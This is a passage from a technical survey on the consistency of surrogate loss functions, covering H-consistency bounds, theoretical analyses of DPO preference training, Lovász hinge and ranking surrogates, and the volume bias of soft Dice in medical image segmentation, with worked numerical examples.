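M is the minimizability gap. To calculate it, first find the lowest average loss that one model from the class can achieve over all inputs. Then suppose one could pick a different model from the class for each input, and find the average loss in that case. The gap is the difference:

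M(H) = R\*(H) − average over x of C\*(H, x)

where C\*(H, x) is the lowest expected loss that any model in the class can achieve on the input x alone.

In Ben-David and colleagues' example, the best single weight has an average hinge loss of 0.945. A separate weight for each position would bring the loss to zero, so the gap for the hinge loss is 0.945. The gap for the error rate is 0.10. For linear classifiers with unlimited weights, the hinge loss has an H-consistency bound with Γ(t) = t. For the classifier at w = −1, whose error rate is 90 percent, the bound is

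0.90 − 0.10 + 0.10 ≤ 0 + 0.945

The inequality holds, but it does not rule out the failure, because the minimizability gap is large enough to allow it.

The gap is zero for the class of all functions, and Mao and colleagues show that it never exceeds the approximation error, the difference between the lowest loss in the class and the lowest loss over all functions. It can be much smaller than that error. For example, if there is only one input, the gap is zero even when the class cannot produce a good score for it. Zhong notes that the gap depends on both the class and the data distribution, and that one cannot hope to estimate it. H-consistency bounds can therefore help compare surrogates in theory, but they can rarely certify a particular trained model.

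### Direct Preference Optimization as a surrogate

Two proofs from 2026 apply this kind of analysis to language models and seem to contradict each other. Both concern training on human preferences, where each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that people preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains on such pairs with the logistic loss. It gives each answer a score based on how much training has changed its probability:

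score = τ log(new probability / original probability)

The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and τ is a constant. Before training, both scores are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, then with τ = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as a surrogate for the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half right. A positive margin means only that training made the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one. If the other answer was 100 times as probable as the preferred one before training and is 25 times as probable afterwards, the pair counts as right. A pair can also count as right when both answers have become less probable.

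They prove that for any function of a prompt and two answers,

lost accuracy ≤ √2 × √(surrogate excess)

This is the square-root transfer of the logistic loss again, and here the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose people prefer the first answer with probability η and the model predicts q. The surrogate excess on this pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, D = η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)).
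2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the difference between the probabilities: |η − q| ≤ √(D/2).
3. The model picks the less popular answer only if η and q lie on opposite sides of ½, and this costs at most 2|η − q| in accuracy. Combining this with step 2 gives √2 × √D. Convexity then extends the bound from one pair to the average over all pairs, as it did for the transfer function.

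This result treats a pair of answers as a single input that can have any score. Wills and colleagues do not present it as new.

DPO cannot choose those scores freely, because it gives each answer one score and compares two answers by subtracting their scores. If people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time, scores that match these figures imply that they prefer A to C 78 percent of the time. If the true figure is 60 percent, no set of scores fits all three pairs. Wills and colleagues measure this mismatch by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers, which gives zero when scores can fit exactly. They prove that when the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a mismatch keeps the surrogate excess above a positive minimum, however large the network is.

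This minimum does not always reduce accuracy. In the example with A, B and C, the best-fitting scores still rank the answers correctly. But if most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, any set of scores gets at least one of the three pairs wrong or tied.

### Pairs that every model scores almost alike

Earlier in the same year, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, proved that no useful H-consistency bound exists for DPO's loss if the model class meets three conditions. The class must be able to rank any single pair of answers correctly, and it must include a model that gives every answer a score of zero. For any positive number, however small, there must also be a pair of answers whose scores differ by less than that number in every model in the class. They argue that neural networks meet this last condition because they are continuous functions, which give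 similar scores to similar answers.

The proof needs only one pair of answers. Suppose people always prefer the second, and no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.001.

- The best model has a margin of 0.001 and a loss of log(1 + exp(−0.001)) = 0.6926. It ranks the pair correctly.
- The zero model has a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2 = 0.6931. Mohri and Zhong's rule for ties always picks the first answer, so its ranking error is 1.

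The zero model's surrogate excess is about 0.0005, but its excess ranking error is 1. With a single pair, both minimizability gaps are zero, so Γ(0.0005) must be at least 1. Pairs with even closer scores show that Γ must be at least 1 at any positive surrogate excess. Since the ranking error never exceeds 1, the bound gives no information.

The two theorems are compatible because they measure surrogate excess against different baselines. Wills and colleagues compare a model with the best possible function, which could give this pair an enormous margin and a loss of almost zero. The zero model's excess is then 0.693, and their bound allows it to lose all its accuracy. Mohri and Zhong compare it with the best model in the class, whose surrogate loss is barely lower than the zero model's.

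The proof as written relies on the rule for ties. If a tie counted as half right, the zero model's error would be 0.5. But the conclusion holds without a tie, since a model that scores the wrong answer 0.001 higher than the right one has a surrogate excess of only 0.001 and an error of 1 under any rule for ties.

The other conditions limit the theorem more. It concerns the worst possible distribution, in which every comparison is between answers that the class can barely tell apart. If such pairs make up 1 percent of the data, misranking them all adds 1 percentage point to the error rate, and these errors may not matter because the answers are so similar. The failure would also be easy to notice. A misranked pair always has a loss of at least 0.693, the value before any training, so a model with a low average loss still makes few ranking errors. Only the excess loss over the best model in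 the class is misleading.

The condition on similar scores also rules out a class that can multiply its scores by any constant, because scaling can make the gap between the scores of a correctly ranked pair arbitrarily large. Mohri and Zhong prove that for such a class, if a finite set of pairs has consistent labels and the model can rank all of them correctly, driving the DPO loss to zero also removes every ranking error. Fine-tuning in practice lies between the two cases, since networks have no fixed limit on their scores, but short training and small weight updates keep the scores from growing very far. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for classes with limited scores, but it does not show that typical DPO training fails.

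### Margins that depend on the difference between answers

Mohri and Zhong address this by requiring a minimum margin γ. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(γ − m)), so a pair with a margin of zero now has the loss that a pair misranked by γ had before. They prove a bound for this loss that divides the surrogate excess by log(1 + exp(γ)) and adds a penalty if the models cannot reach the margin.

That penalty can cancel the benefit. Suppose the class can separate a pair by at most K, and people always prefer the same answer:

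| Required margin γ | Factor on surrogate excess | Added penalty, K = 2 | Added penalty, K = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.9998 |

For the pair in the negative theorem, the penalty is almost 1, so requiring a margin does not restore a useful guarantee. Even when K is 2, a larger margin reduces one term and increases the other. Mohri and Zhong find that losses with steeper growth have smaller penalties. A cubic hinge loss reduces the penalty at γ = 5 and K = 2 from 0.61 to 0.30. However, in Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, steep growth also makes a loss vulnerable to distant, mislabelled points.

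A loss with a fixed margin would also push the model to score "Yes, that's right" and "Yes, that is right" as differently as a correct answer and a false one, even though they mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong therefore make the margin proportional to the distance between the answers, calculated for example from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They call the method structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO. For near-synonyms the margin is almost zero, so the loss is almost the same as the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs that the negative theorem is about. The model may therefore misrank these pairs, which is reasonable if the difference hardly matters.

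They tested this on 100 artificial pairs of near-identical answers. Ordinary DPO stopped at a loss of 0.170, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. They attribute the lower loss to the relaxed margin, but the numbers do not fit this explanation well. Ordinary DPO requires no margin, so its loss is never higher than SA-DPO's for the same scores. The model trained with SA-DPO also separated the near-synonyms more widely, by about 6.3 compared with 1.7 for ordinary DPO.

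Results on real preference data are more favourable. Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a public set of about 7,000 comparisons. They split the test pairs by how much the two answers differed in meaning.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, distinct answers | Ranking accuracy, similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.4% | 72.7% |
| SimPO (fixed margin) | 78.7% | 73.3% |
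| SA-DPO | 79.8% | 74.6% |

These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points, so the improvement over DPO is probably real. SimPO also differs from DPO in not comparing the model with its original version, so the table does not isolate the effect of a fixed margin.

They also had the trained models answer conversational prompts. PairRM, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, chose SA-DPO's answer over DPO's 58.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the models were equal. Mohri and Zhong give no error range, but the standard error would be about 5 points with 100 comparisons and about 1.6 with 1,000. The result suggests that adjusting the margin helps, but it does not test the theorem, because that would require varying how far the models can separate similar answers.

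The win rate is nevertheless closer to what users want than the ranking error in either theorem. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that ranking accuracy uses stored pairs of answers that the trained model may rarely produce. A model can rank two such answers correctly and still write a worse one, so even a perfect consistency bound for ranking would leave a metric gap. They prove that only some form of win rate respects both people's preferences and how often the model produces each answer, and that improving the DPO loss does not necessarily improve the win rate. Training directly on the win rate avoids this mismatch, but in their experiments it did worse than the theory suggested because the objective was hard to optimize.

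## Proofs that some surrogates have the wrong optimum

A richer model class fixes the failures of linear classifiers, because the surrogate's optimum is correct and the model only has to reach it. Some surrogates have the wrong optimum even if the model can represent any function and has unlimited data. The Lovász hinge is one of them, although Yu and Blaschko designed it for a specific target loss.

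### Which problem a surrogate solves

A convex loss made of finitely many flat pieces always solves some prediction problem exactly, but not necessarily the intended one. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019), in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, proved this with a construction they call an embedding. It places each possible prediction at a point in the space of scores, and two conditions must hold:

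- At each of these points, the surrogate equals the target loss of that prediction, whatever the true label is.
- A prediction is optimal for the target exactly when its point is optimal for the surrogate.

For the hinge loss, a score of 1 can represent the prediction +1, and a score of −1 the prediction −1. At these scores the loss is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and the score of the more probable label is always optimal. The hinge loss therefore embeds twice the zero-one loss, and the factor of 2 does not change which prediction is best.

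For other losses of this kind, the corners determine the embedded problem. Changing the label probabilities tilts the flat pieces of the expected loss but leaves the creases between them in place, so the lowest value always occurs at one of a fixed, finite list of points. Each point on the list acts as a prediction, and the surrogate's values there are its losses. A decision rule that assigns all scores near an optimal set to a prediction inside it makes the surrogate consistent for this embedded problem. The surrogate has the wrong optimum for the intended problem when a point on the list matches none of the intended predictions and is the only optimum for some label probabilities.

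### A case with two labels

Suppose a model labels two pixels, and any mistake gives a loss of 1, whether it affects one pixel or both. The Lovász hinge weights each pixel's hinge error by the amount it adds to the target loss, so here it equals the larger of the two errors. If the labelling (+,+) has probability 0.4 and the other three have probability 0.2 each, the best prediction is (+,+), which is wrong 60 percent of the time.

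| Scores | Loss if (+,+) | Loss if (+,−) | Loss if (−,+) | Loss if (−,−) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The other corners have expected losses of 1.4 or 1.6, so the surrogate is lowest at (0, 0). If the 0.4 moves to (−,−), the best prediction becomes (−,−), but the surrogate is still lowest at (0, 0), again with 1.0 against 1.2. The same happens for the other two labellings. Because the optimal scores are identical in all four cases, no decision rule can recover the best prediction in every case. Any labelling that a rule assigns to (0, 0) is wrong 80 percent of the time in three of the four.

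The failure requires uncertain labels. If a labelling has probability p, the expected loss at its corner is 2(1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is above ½. The surrogate's optimum is therefore correct if one labelling has a probability above ½, but this is rare with many pixels. If 10 pixels are independent and each is 90 percent certain, the most probable labelling has a probability of only 35 percent.

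### The structured abstain problem

In the example, a score of zero amounts to declining to answer. Finocchiaro and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is true for every submodular set function f that starts at zero and never falls as mistakes accumulate. The Lovász hinge embeds a problem in which the model may label each pixel +1 or −1 or abstain on it. If W is the set of wrongly labelled pixels and A the set of abstentions, the loss is

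f(W) + f(W ∪ A)

Without abstentions, this is twice the intended loss. Abstained pixels count only in the second term.

Abstaining helps because each further mistake adds less to the loss. With f(S) = √|S| and two pixels whose labels are independent coin flips, a guess gets one pixel wrong half the time, and neither or both wrong a quarter of the time each, for an average loss of 1.71. Abstaining on both always gives a loss of √2, or 1.41. If each mistake added a fixed amount, which makes f modular, guessing and abstaining would have the same average loss. Abstaining on just one pixel never gives a lower average loss than the better of the two guesses for that pixel. In the table, the loss of 1.4 at (1, 0) is the average of the 1.2 and 1.6 for the two ways of filling in the second label.

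The general proof of inconsistency takes three steps:

1. If all labellings are equally likely and f is not modular, abstaining on every pixel has a lower loss than any complete labelling.
2. Make one labelling, y, slightly more likely. It is now the target's only best answer, but the surrogate still has an optimum that abstains on at least one pixel.
3. Flip y on the abstained pixels, and make this new labelling the more likely one instead. By symmetry, the same abstaining prediction is still optimal for the surrogate, but the target's best answer has changed.

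Unless f is modular, the Lovász hinge is inconsistent under every decision rule, because one set of scores would have to produce two different answers. When f is modular, the loss is a weighted sum of ordinary hinge losses, and taking the sign of each score works as the decision rule.

### What the proof covers for the Jaccard loss

This argument assumes that f does not depend on the true labels, but the Jaccard loss does, since a missed pixel increases the loss more when the object is small. *The Structured Abstain Problem and the Lovász Hinge* (Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Nueve, 2022) covered only functions that do not depend on the labels. The 2025 paper added a theorem that the Lovász hinge combined with the sign rule is inconsistent for the Jaccard loss with three or more pixels. The theorem does not cover other decision rules, and it cannot extend to every label-dependent function. For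 example, if the loss is 1 whenever the model misses any foreground pixel, marking the whole image as foreground is always optimal for both target and surrogate, so the surrogate is trivially consistent.

A three-pixel image shows the failure for Jaccard. Suppose the true labelling is all background with probability either 0.23 or 0.44, and the other seven labellings are equally likely.

| Scores | Jaccard loss (blank: 0.23) | Surrogate (blank: 0.23) | Jaccard loss (blank: 0.44) | Surrogate (blank: 0.44) |
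|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), all foreground | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| (−1, −1, −1), all background | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | depends on the rule | 1.00 | depends on the rule | 1.00 |

The surrogate loss has its unique minimum at (0, 0, 0). When the blank image has a probability of 0.23, the best prediction is all foreground. A sign rule that breaks ties in favour of foreground gives that prediction at exactly zero, but training only gets close to zero. Three scores of −0.001 have a surrogate loss of 1.0005, almost the minimum, and the sign rule turns them into a blank image. No other decision rule can be right in both cases, because the surrogate's optimum stays the same while the best prediction changes from all foreground to all background.

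### Making use of abstention

One remedy is to let the model abstain on some pixels, since the Lovász hinge does solve that version of the problem. Abstaining wherever a score is close to zero is inconsistent in general. Finocchiaro and colleagues instead sort the k pixels by absolute score and look for gaps of at least 1/k between consecutive values. They cut the list at the gap nearest to a chosen threshold τ, label the pixels above the cut by the sign of their scores, and abstain on the rest. The same rule works for every set function their theory covers.

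They tested it on Pascal VOC photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, with all the object classes merged into one foreground class.

| Threshold τ | Pixels abstained on | Accuracy on the rest | Jaccard index on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 87.9% | 0.641 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 88.3% | 0.648 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 89.9% | 0.683 |

These figures imply that the sign rule would have correctly labelled only about 55 percent of the pixels skipped at τ = 1, little better than chance. The abstentions mark the uncertain parts of an image, which a doctor, for example, could check by hand. The experiment did not include simpler methods, such as skipping pixels to which a network trained on cross-entropy gives a probability near ½. It also did not measure how much the wrong optimum reduces accuracy when a model has to label every pixel.

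Finocchiaro and colleagues obtain a consistent version for more than two classes by encoding each class as a string of bits. This encoding cannot express the usual average of per-class Jaccard losses, so it is still unknown whether a consistent version exists for that metric.

### Hinge losses for many classes

The two-label example could equally describe four classes, none with a majority, instead of pixels. The popular multiclass hinge loss that Crammer and Singer proposed in 2001 fails in the same way. Its value is max(0, 1 + highest other score − score of the correct class). Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1. Raising the first class's score by a small amount g lowers the loss to 1 − g when that class is correct and raises it to 1 + g otherwise, so the expected loss rises by 0.6g − 0.4g = 0.2g. Equal scores are therefore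 optimal whichever class has probability 0.4.

Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, note that this loss often works well in practice despite its inconsistency. This is probably because in many data sets nearly every example has a clear majority label.

In top-k classification, a model names the k most likely classes, and one hinge loss for this task has a wrong optimum. Suppose k = 2 and three classes have probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. The scores (1, 0, 0) uniquely minimize the expected loss, at 0.75. They remain optimal if the second and third classes swap probabilities, even though the correct pair changes. Finocchiaro and colleagues (2019) conclude that no decision rule can repair this loss.

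### Ranking

A different convex surrogate would work in these examples, but for some ranking metrics no convex surrogate works if the model gives each item one score and sorts by it. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that many common ranking losses are inconsistent, even when the data contain little noise. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari (2012), in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, then ruled out every convex function of the scores for three metrics, including average precision. Average precision is calculated by finding, at each relevant result in the ranked list, the share of results up to that point that are relevant, and then averaging these shares.

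An example shows why convexity is the obstacle. Half the people who search for "jaguar" want two pages about the car, A and B, and the other half want two about the animal, C and D. The ranking A, B, C, D has an average precision of 1 for the first group and 0.42 for the second, for a mean of 0.71. The mixed ranking A, C, B, D scores 0.83 and 0.50, for a mean of 0.67. The best rankings therefore keep each pair together.

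Any convex surrogate that treats the four pages alike has an optimum where all four get equal scores. Swapping A with B, C with D, or one pair with the other does not change the expected loss. Averaging any set of scores over these swaps and their combinations gives every page the same score, and because the surrogate is convex, the averaged scores are at least as good as the original ones. Tiny changes to the equal scores can produce any ranking, including the mixed ones, while barely increasing the surrogate loss.

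### Adversarial robustness

A similar contradiction arises for adversarial error, which counts a prediction as wrong if an attacker could make it wrong with a small change to the input. The usual surrogate applies a convex, non-increasing loss φ to the margin at the worst input the attacker can reach.

Suppose an attacker can change either of two inputs into the other, and each input's label is a coin flip. A classifier that gives both inputs the same label has an adversarial error of 50 percent. Suppose instead that the classifier scores the first input 0.001 and the second −0.001. The attacker chooses the second input when the true label is +1 and the first when it is −1, so the classifier is always wrong. Its surrogate loss is φ(−0.001), which is almost equal to φ(0). Because φ is convex, φ(0) is the lowest expected loss that any pair of scores can achieve. A classifier can therefore have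 a nearly optimal surrogate loss and an adversarial error of 100 percent.

This failure occurs even when the model can be any function, so it is separate from Zhong's negative results for particular model classes. No convex loss avoids it, because a surrogate that does must give a score of zero a higher expected loss than a confident guess when both labels are equally likely.

### Disagreement discrepancy

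Researchers are still finding inconsistent surrogates in methods meant to make models more reliable. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model will work on scans from a new machine, but has no labels for them. One approach is to train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on new data minus the rate on old data. The highest discrepancy a critic can reach is used to calculate an upper bound on the first model's error on the new data.

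Disagreement, like error, is a count of yes-or-no outcomes, so critics train on surrogates. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two existing surrogates are inconsistent for more than two classes. Both use cross-entropy to reward agreement on old data, but they reward disagreement on new data differently.

Suppose a type of scan makes up 10 percent of the new data and 9 percent of the old, and the first model assigns it class 1 out of three. A critic that disagrees on these scans gains 10 points and loses 9, so it should disagree. One of the existing losses averages −log p over all the other classes, where p is the critic's probability for a class. Relative to the new data, this gives class 1 a weight of 0.9 and each other class a weight of ½. The optimal probabilities are proportional to these weights, which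 makes them 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, so the critic chooses class 1 and agrees with the first model. With three classes, this loss gives the wrong answer whenever the ratio of old to new data is between 0.5 and 1. For the other loss, the range is 0.75 to 1.

Marchant and colleagues instead use −log(1 − q), where q is the critic's probability for the first model's class. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. They give a proof that the surrogate is then consistent for any number of classes, but the example contradicts that result if the critic predicts its most probable class. The optimal q is again 0.47. If the other two classes get 0.50 and 0.03, the critic disagrees with the first model, but if they get 0.265 each, it agrees. The surrogate loss is the same either way. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever q is below ½ would give the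 right answer in both cases.

The new loss nevertheless did better in tests, reaching a higher discrepancy than one of the older losses in almost 80 percent of 130 combinations of data shift and model. A higher value is better because underestimating the discrepancy makes the error bound look tighter than it is. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but with both losses the true error exceeded the strictest bounds more often than it should have. The new loss may do better because its gradient raises the scores of the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities, so one of them tends to move ahead of the rest.

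A separate test used critics to detect harmful changes in heart disease data with five classes. Changing only the loss raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 new patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. With 500 repetitions per comparison, this is good evidence that the choice of surrogate mattered.

### Guarantees for inconsistent surrogates

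An inconsistent surrogate can still limit the target loss. Its transfer function is zero up to some level η of target excess and positive beyond it. Driving the surrogate excess to zero then guarantees a target excess of at most η. Struminsky and colleagues derived a lower bound on this function for a quadratic surrogate, in which the model scores each possible prediction and learns to match the score to the negative of that prediction's loss.

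They applied the bound to average precision. Five items have 120 possible rankings, so the model builds the 120 scores from a smaller set of numbers. With 15 numbers, one for each item and one for each pair of items, the surrogate is consistent. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only surrogates with one score per item. But finding the highest-scoring ranking is then a quadratic assignment problem, which is usually NP-hard. With five numbers, the model only has to sort them, and η is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search engine might accept this inconsistency to get fast answers, but η grows with the number of items.

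Inconsistency can also speed up learning. Suppose a model sorts photographs into 1,000 species from 20 families, and the loss for confusing two species is 0.1 if they belong to the same family and 1 otherwise. A surrogate that scores only families does not distinguish species within a family, so η is 0.1. But its guaranteed rate of progress towards that level is much better, because the rate worsens roughly in proportion to the number of groups the model has to distinguish, and the model now distinguishes 20 families instead of 1,000 species. If training time is short, the inconsistent surrogate may have the better guarantee.

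Other researchers still aim for full consistency but restrict the data, for instance by assuming that one label is much more likely than the rest. Struminsky and colleagues object that nobody can verify such assumptions on real data. Their bound doesn't need them, but it applies to the worst case, so the actual loss may be far below η.

### Convexity, consistency and the number of scores

The ranking example is one case of a general conflict between consistency and computation. A convex surrogate that is consistent for the error rate with n classes needs at least n − 1 scores. For an image, each labelling is a class, so 16 pixels with two possible labels each give 65,536 classes. The general embedding construction may need as many scores as there are labellings, whereas the Lovász hinge needs only one per pixel. *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*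 (2021) describes how people can be forced to give up consistency because computing with so many scores is impractical.

Nueve, Kimpara and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off Consistency and Dimensionality of Convex Surrogates for the Mode*, studied surrogates that use fewer scores. For example, four classes can be placed at the corners of a square, so that two scores describe a point, and the loss can be the squared distance to the correct corner. The optimum is then the average of the corners, weighted by their probabilities. It is the centre if either pair of opposite corners has a probability of ½ each. Whichever class the decision rule assigns to the centre therefore has a probability of zero in one of these two cases. Nueve and colleagues call this a hallucination, and they proved that it can occur in every such arrangement of n classes with fewer than n − 1 scores.

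But the answer is correct if one class is sufficiently likely. For the square, a probability above ½ is enough, because the majority class then determines the sign of both scores. Nueve and colleagues also restore full consistency by solving separate problems with n/2 scores each. These can run in parallel, but their number grows with the square of n.

Another option is to change the target so that the model may abstain when no class has a majority. A convex surrogate with about log₂ n scores is then consistent, so 1,024 classes need 10 scores instead of 1,023.

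The last option is to give up convexity. This matters little for neural networks, whose training loss is not convex in the weights anyway. Yang and Koyejo, who proved that the top-k hinge is inconsistent, also proposed a consistent, non-convex surrogate for the same task, as Finocchiaro and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper.

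## Experiments in image segmentation

Soft Dice puts predicted probabilities into the Dice formula. In theory, a model trained with it should predict the wrong volume when part of an image is uncertain, and controlled experiments have measured this error. Doctors often need that volume, for example to see whether a tumour is growing or how much brain tissue a stroke has destroyed.

### The predicted error in volume

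Suppose a lesion has a core of size 1 that is certain. Next to it is a region, also of size 1, that belongs to the lesion with probability 0.6, either as a whole or not at all. The model marks the core and gives the uncertain region a probability q. The true size is 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so the expected soft Dice score is

0.6 × 2(1 + q) / (3 + q) + 0.4 × 2 / (2 + q)

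| q | Predicted volume | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.841 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.867 |

The score rises with q, so the best choice is q = 1. The predicted volume is then 2, although the expected volume is 1.6. If the region's probability were 0.4, the best q would be 0, and the predicted volume would be 1, although the expected volume would be 1.4. The best q for this lesion is always 0 or 1, because the slope of the score can change from negative to positive as q rises but not the other way. The best q jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability of ½, where the error in volume is largest.

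The expected cross-entropy for the region, −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), is lowest at q = 0.6. Summing the probabilities then gives the correct volume, 1.6. Thresholding them at 0.5 would mark the whole region and give a volume of 2, the same as soft Dice.

Real lesions are usually uncertain in several places, such as opposite sides of a tumour's boundary. *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias* (Bertels, Robben et al., 2019) calculates the optimum for 4 and 16 independent regions. In both cases the jump comes at a probability below ½, so soft Dice overestimates the volume more often than it underestimates it. With a very large number of tiny regions, the jump would come at 0.41 if their combined size were 1, and at 0.31 if it were 4.

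### Measured volumes

Bertels and colleagues tested the prediction on four medical tasks. Two of them, outlining a wisdom tooth on a dental X-ray and a brain tumour on MRI scans (BRATS 2018), have fairly clear answers. The other two concern strokes, and their answers are much less certain. In ISLES 2017, the network has to predict from scans taken before treatment which brain tissue will be dead afterwards. In ISLES 2018, the network receives only CT images, while experts outlined the lesion on MRI.

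They trained three models of increasing complexity on each task, once with cross-entropy and once with soft Dice. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four. The most complex model was a U-Net, a standard network for medical segmentation.

| Task (U-Net) | Dice score, cross-entropy | Dice score, soft Dice | Volume error, cross-entropy | Volume error, soft Dice |
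|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom teeth | 0.924 | 0.932 | Not significant | Not significant |
| BRATS 2018 | 0.763 | 0.826 | −6.8 ml | −1.9 ml |
| ISLES 2017 | 0.177 | 0.343 | −2.9 ml | +13.4 ml |
| ISLES 2018 | 0.454 | 0.527 | −0.9 ml | +5.4 ml |

Soft Dice gave significantly higher Dice scores on all four tasks but, as predicted, overestimated the volume on the two uncertain ones. A weaker model leaves more uncertainty, so its bias should be larger, and the results from the simpler models support this. On ISLES 2017, soft Dice overestimated the volume by 82 ml with logistic regression, 24 ml with a small convolutional network and 13 ml with the U-Net. On BRATS 2018, it overestimated the volume by 276 ml with logistic regression but had no significant bias with the U-Net. With cross-entropy, neither of the simpler models had a significant bias on any task.

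The U-Net trained with cross-entropy on BRATS 2018 is an exception. It significantly underestimated tumour volume, although minimizing cross-entropy should give the correct volume on average. Bertels and colleagues suggest that optimization was difficult because tumours fill only a small part of each image.

*Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice* (Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiments with a larger U-Net. The bias of soft Dice on ISLES 2017 fell to 2.5 ml and was no longer significant, but on ISLES 2018 it was still significant at 6.5 ml. Pretraining the network with cross-entropy did not generally remove the bias.

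With the larger network, the average absolute error for individual patients was lower for soft Dice than for cross-entropy on all three brain tasks, for example 12.1 ml compared with 19.7 ml on BRATS 2018. Cross-entropy's errors were larger but tended to cancel out across patients. Someone estimating the average lesion volume of many patients would therefore want cross-entropy, the unbiased method, while a doctor treating one patient might prefer soft Dice.

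For both losses, Bertels and colleagues fitted a straight line relating predicted to true volumes in the training data and used it to adjust new predictions. After this correction, no significant average bias remained except for soft Dice on BRATS 2018, where the underestimate shrank from 3.9 to 2.3 ml.

### Why the best Dice score can have the wrong volume

Nordström, Maki and colleagues (2023) proved in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* that soft Dice has the right optimum as a surrogate for the Dice score, despite the biased volumes. If predictions approach the lowest possible soft Dice loss, the regions obtained by thresholding them at any fixed value between 0 and 1 approach the highest possible Dice score.

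They define the Dice score for uncertain labels by comparing a region with the pixels' true probabilities. In the example, marking both regions scores 2 × 1.6 / (2 + 1.6) = 0.889, and marking only the core scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1.6) = 0.769. Suppose a model gives the core a probability of 1 and the uncertain region 0.25. Thresholds up to 0.25 mark both regions, and higher ones mark only the core. This prediction's soft score is 0.807, a weighted average of 0.889 and 0.769. Every soft prediction's score is likewise a weighted average of the scores of the regions it gives at different thresholds. It therefore cannot exceed the best region's score, and matches it only if almost every threshold gives a best region.

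The proof also explains why the volumes tend to be too large. The best region contains every pixel whose probability is more than half the highest achievable Dice score. That score is at most 1, so the cut-off is at most ½, and the region is never smaller than the one obtained by thresholding the true probabilities at ½. In an extreme case where every pixel has a 10 percent chance of being foreground, the highest achievable score is 0.18 and the cut-off is 0.09, so the best region is the whole image, ten times the expected volume. Nordström and colleagues also proved that the volume can be too small. If the expected volume is 10 percent of the image, the best region can fill anything from 1 to 100 percent of it.

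For this definition of Dice, soft Dice has no surrogate gap at the optimum, so the volume error comes from a metric gap. In the lesion example, an outline with the correct volume would include 60 percent of the uncertain region and have an expected Dice score of 0.841, compared with 0.867 for the outline that includes the whole region. Even a perfect surrogate for Dice would therefore overestimate the volume. Someone who needs accurate volumes has to use a different metric or correct the volumes afterwards.

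One limit of the proof is that comparing a region with probabilities is the same as averaging its Dice score over the possible true outlines only if these all have the same volume, which they do not in the example. If the uncertain region's probability were 0.47, Nordström and colleagues' definition would favour including it, but the average score would be higher without it (0.843 compared with 0.823). They argue that the difference is usually small in medical imaging, where experts mostly disagree about details of the boundary. It could be larger in a task like ISLES 2017, where the size of the lesion is uncertain.

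Second, the proof assumes that the prediction can be any function. The experiments met this assumption by adjusting each pixel's score directly, without a neural network. They used scans of 19 patients in which five experts had outlined nine pelvic structures. After 200 steps, the predictions matched the theoretical optimum almost exactly.

### Overconfident probabilities

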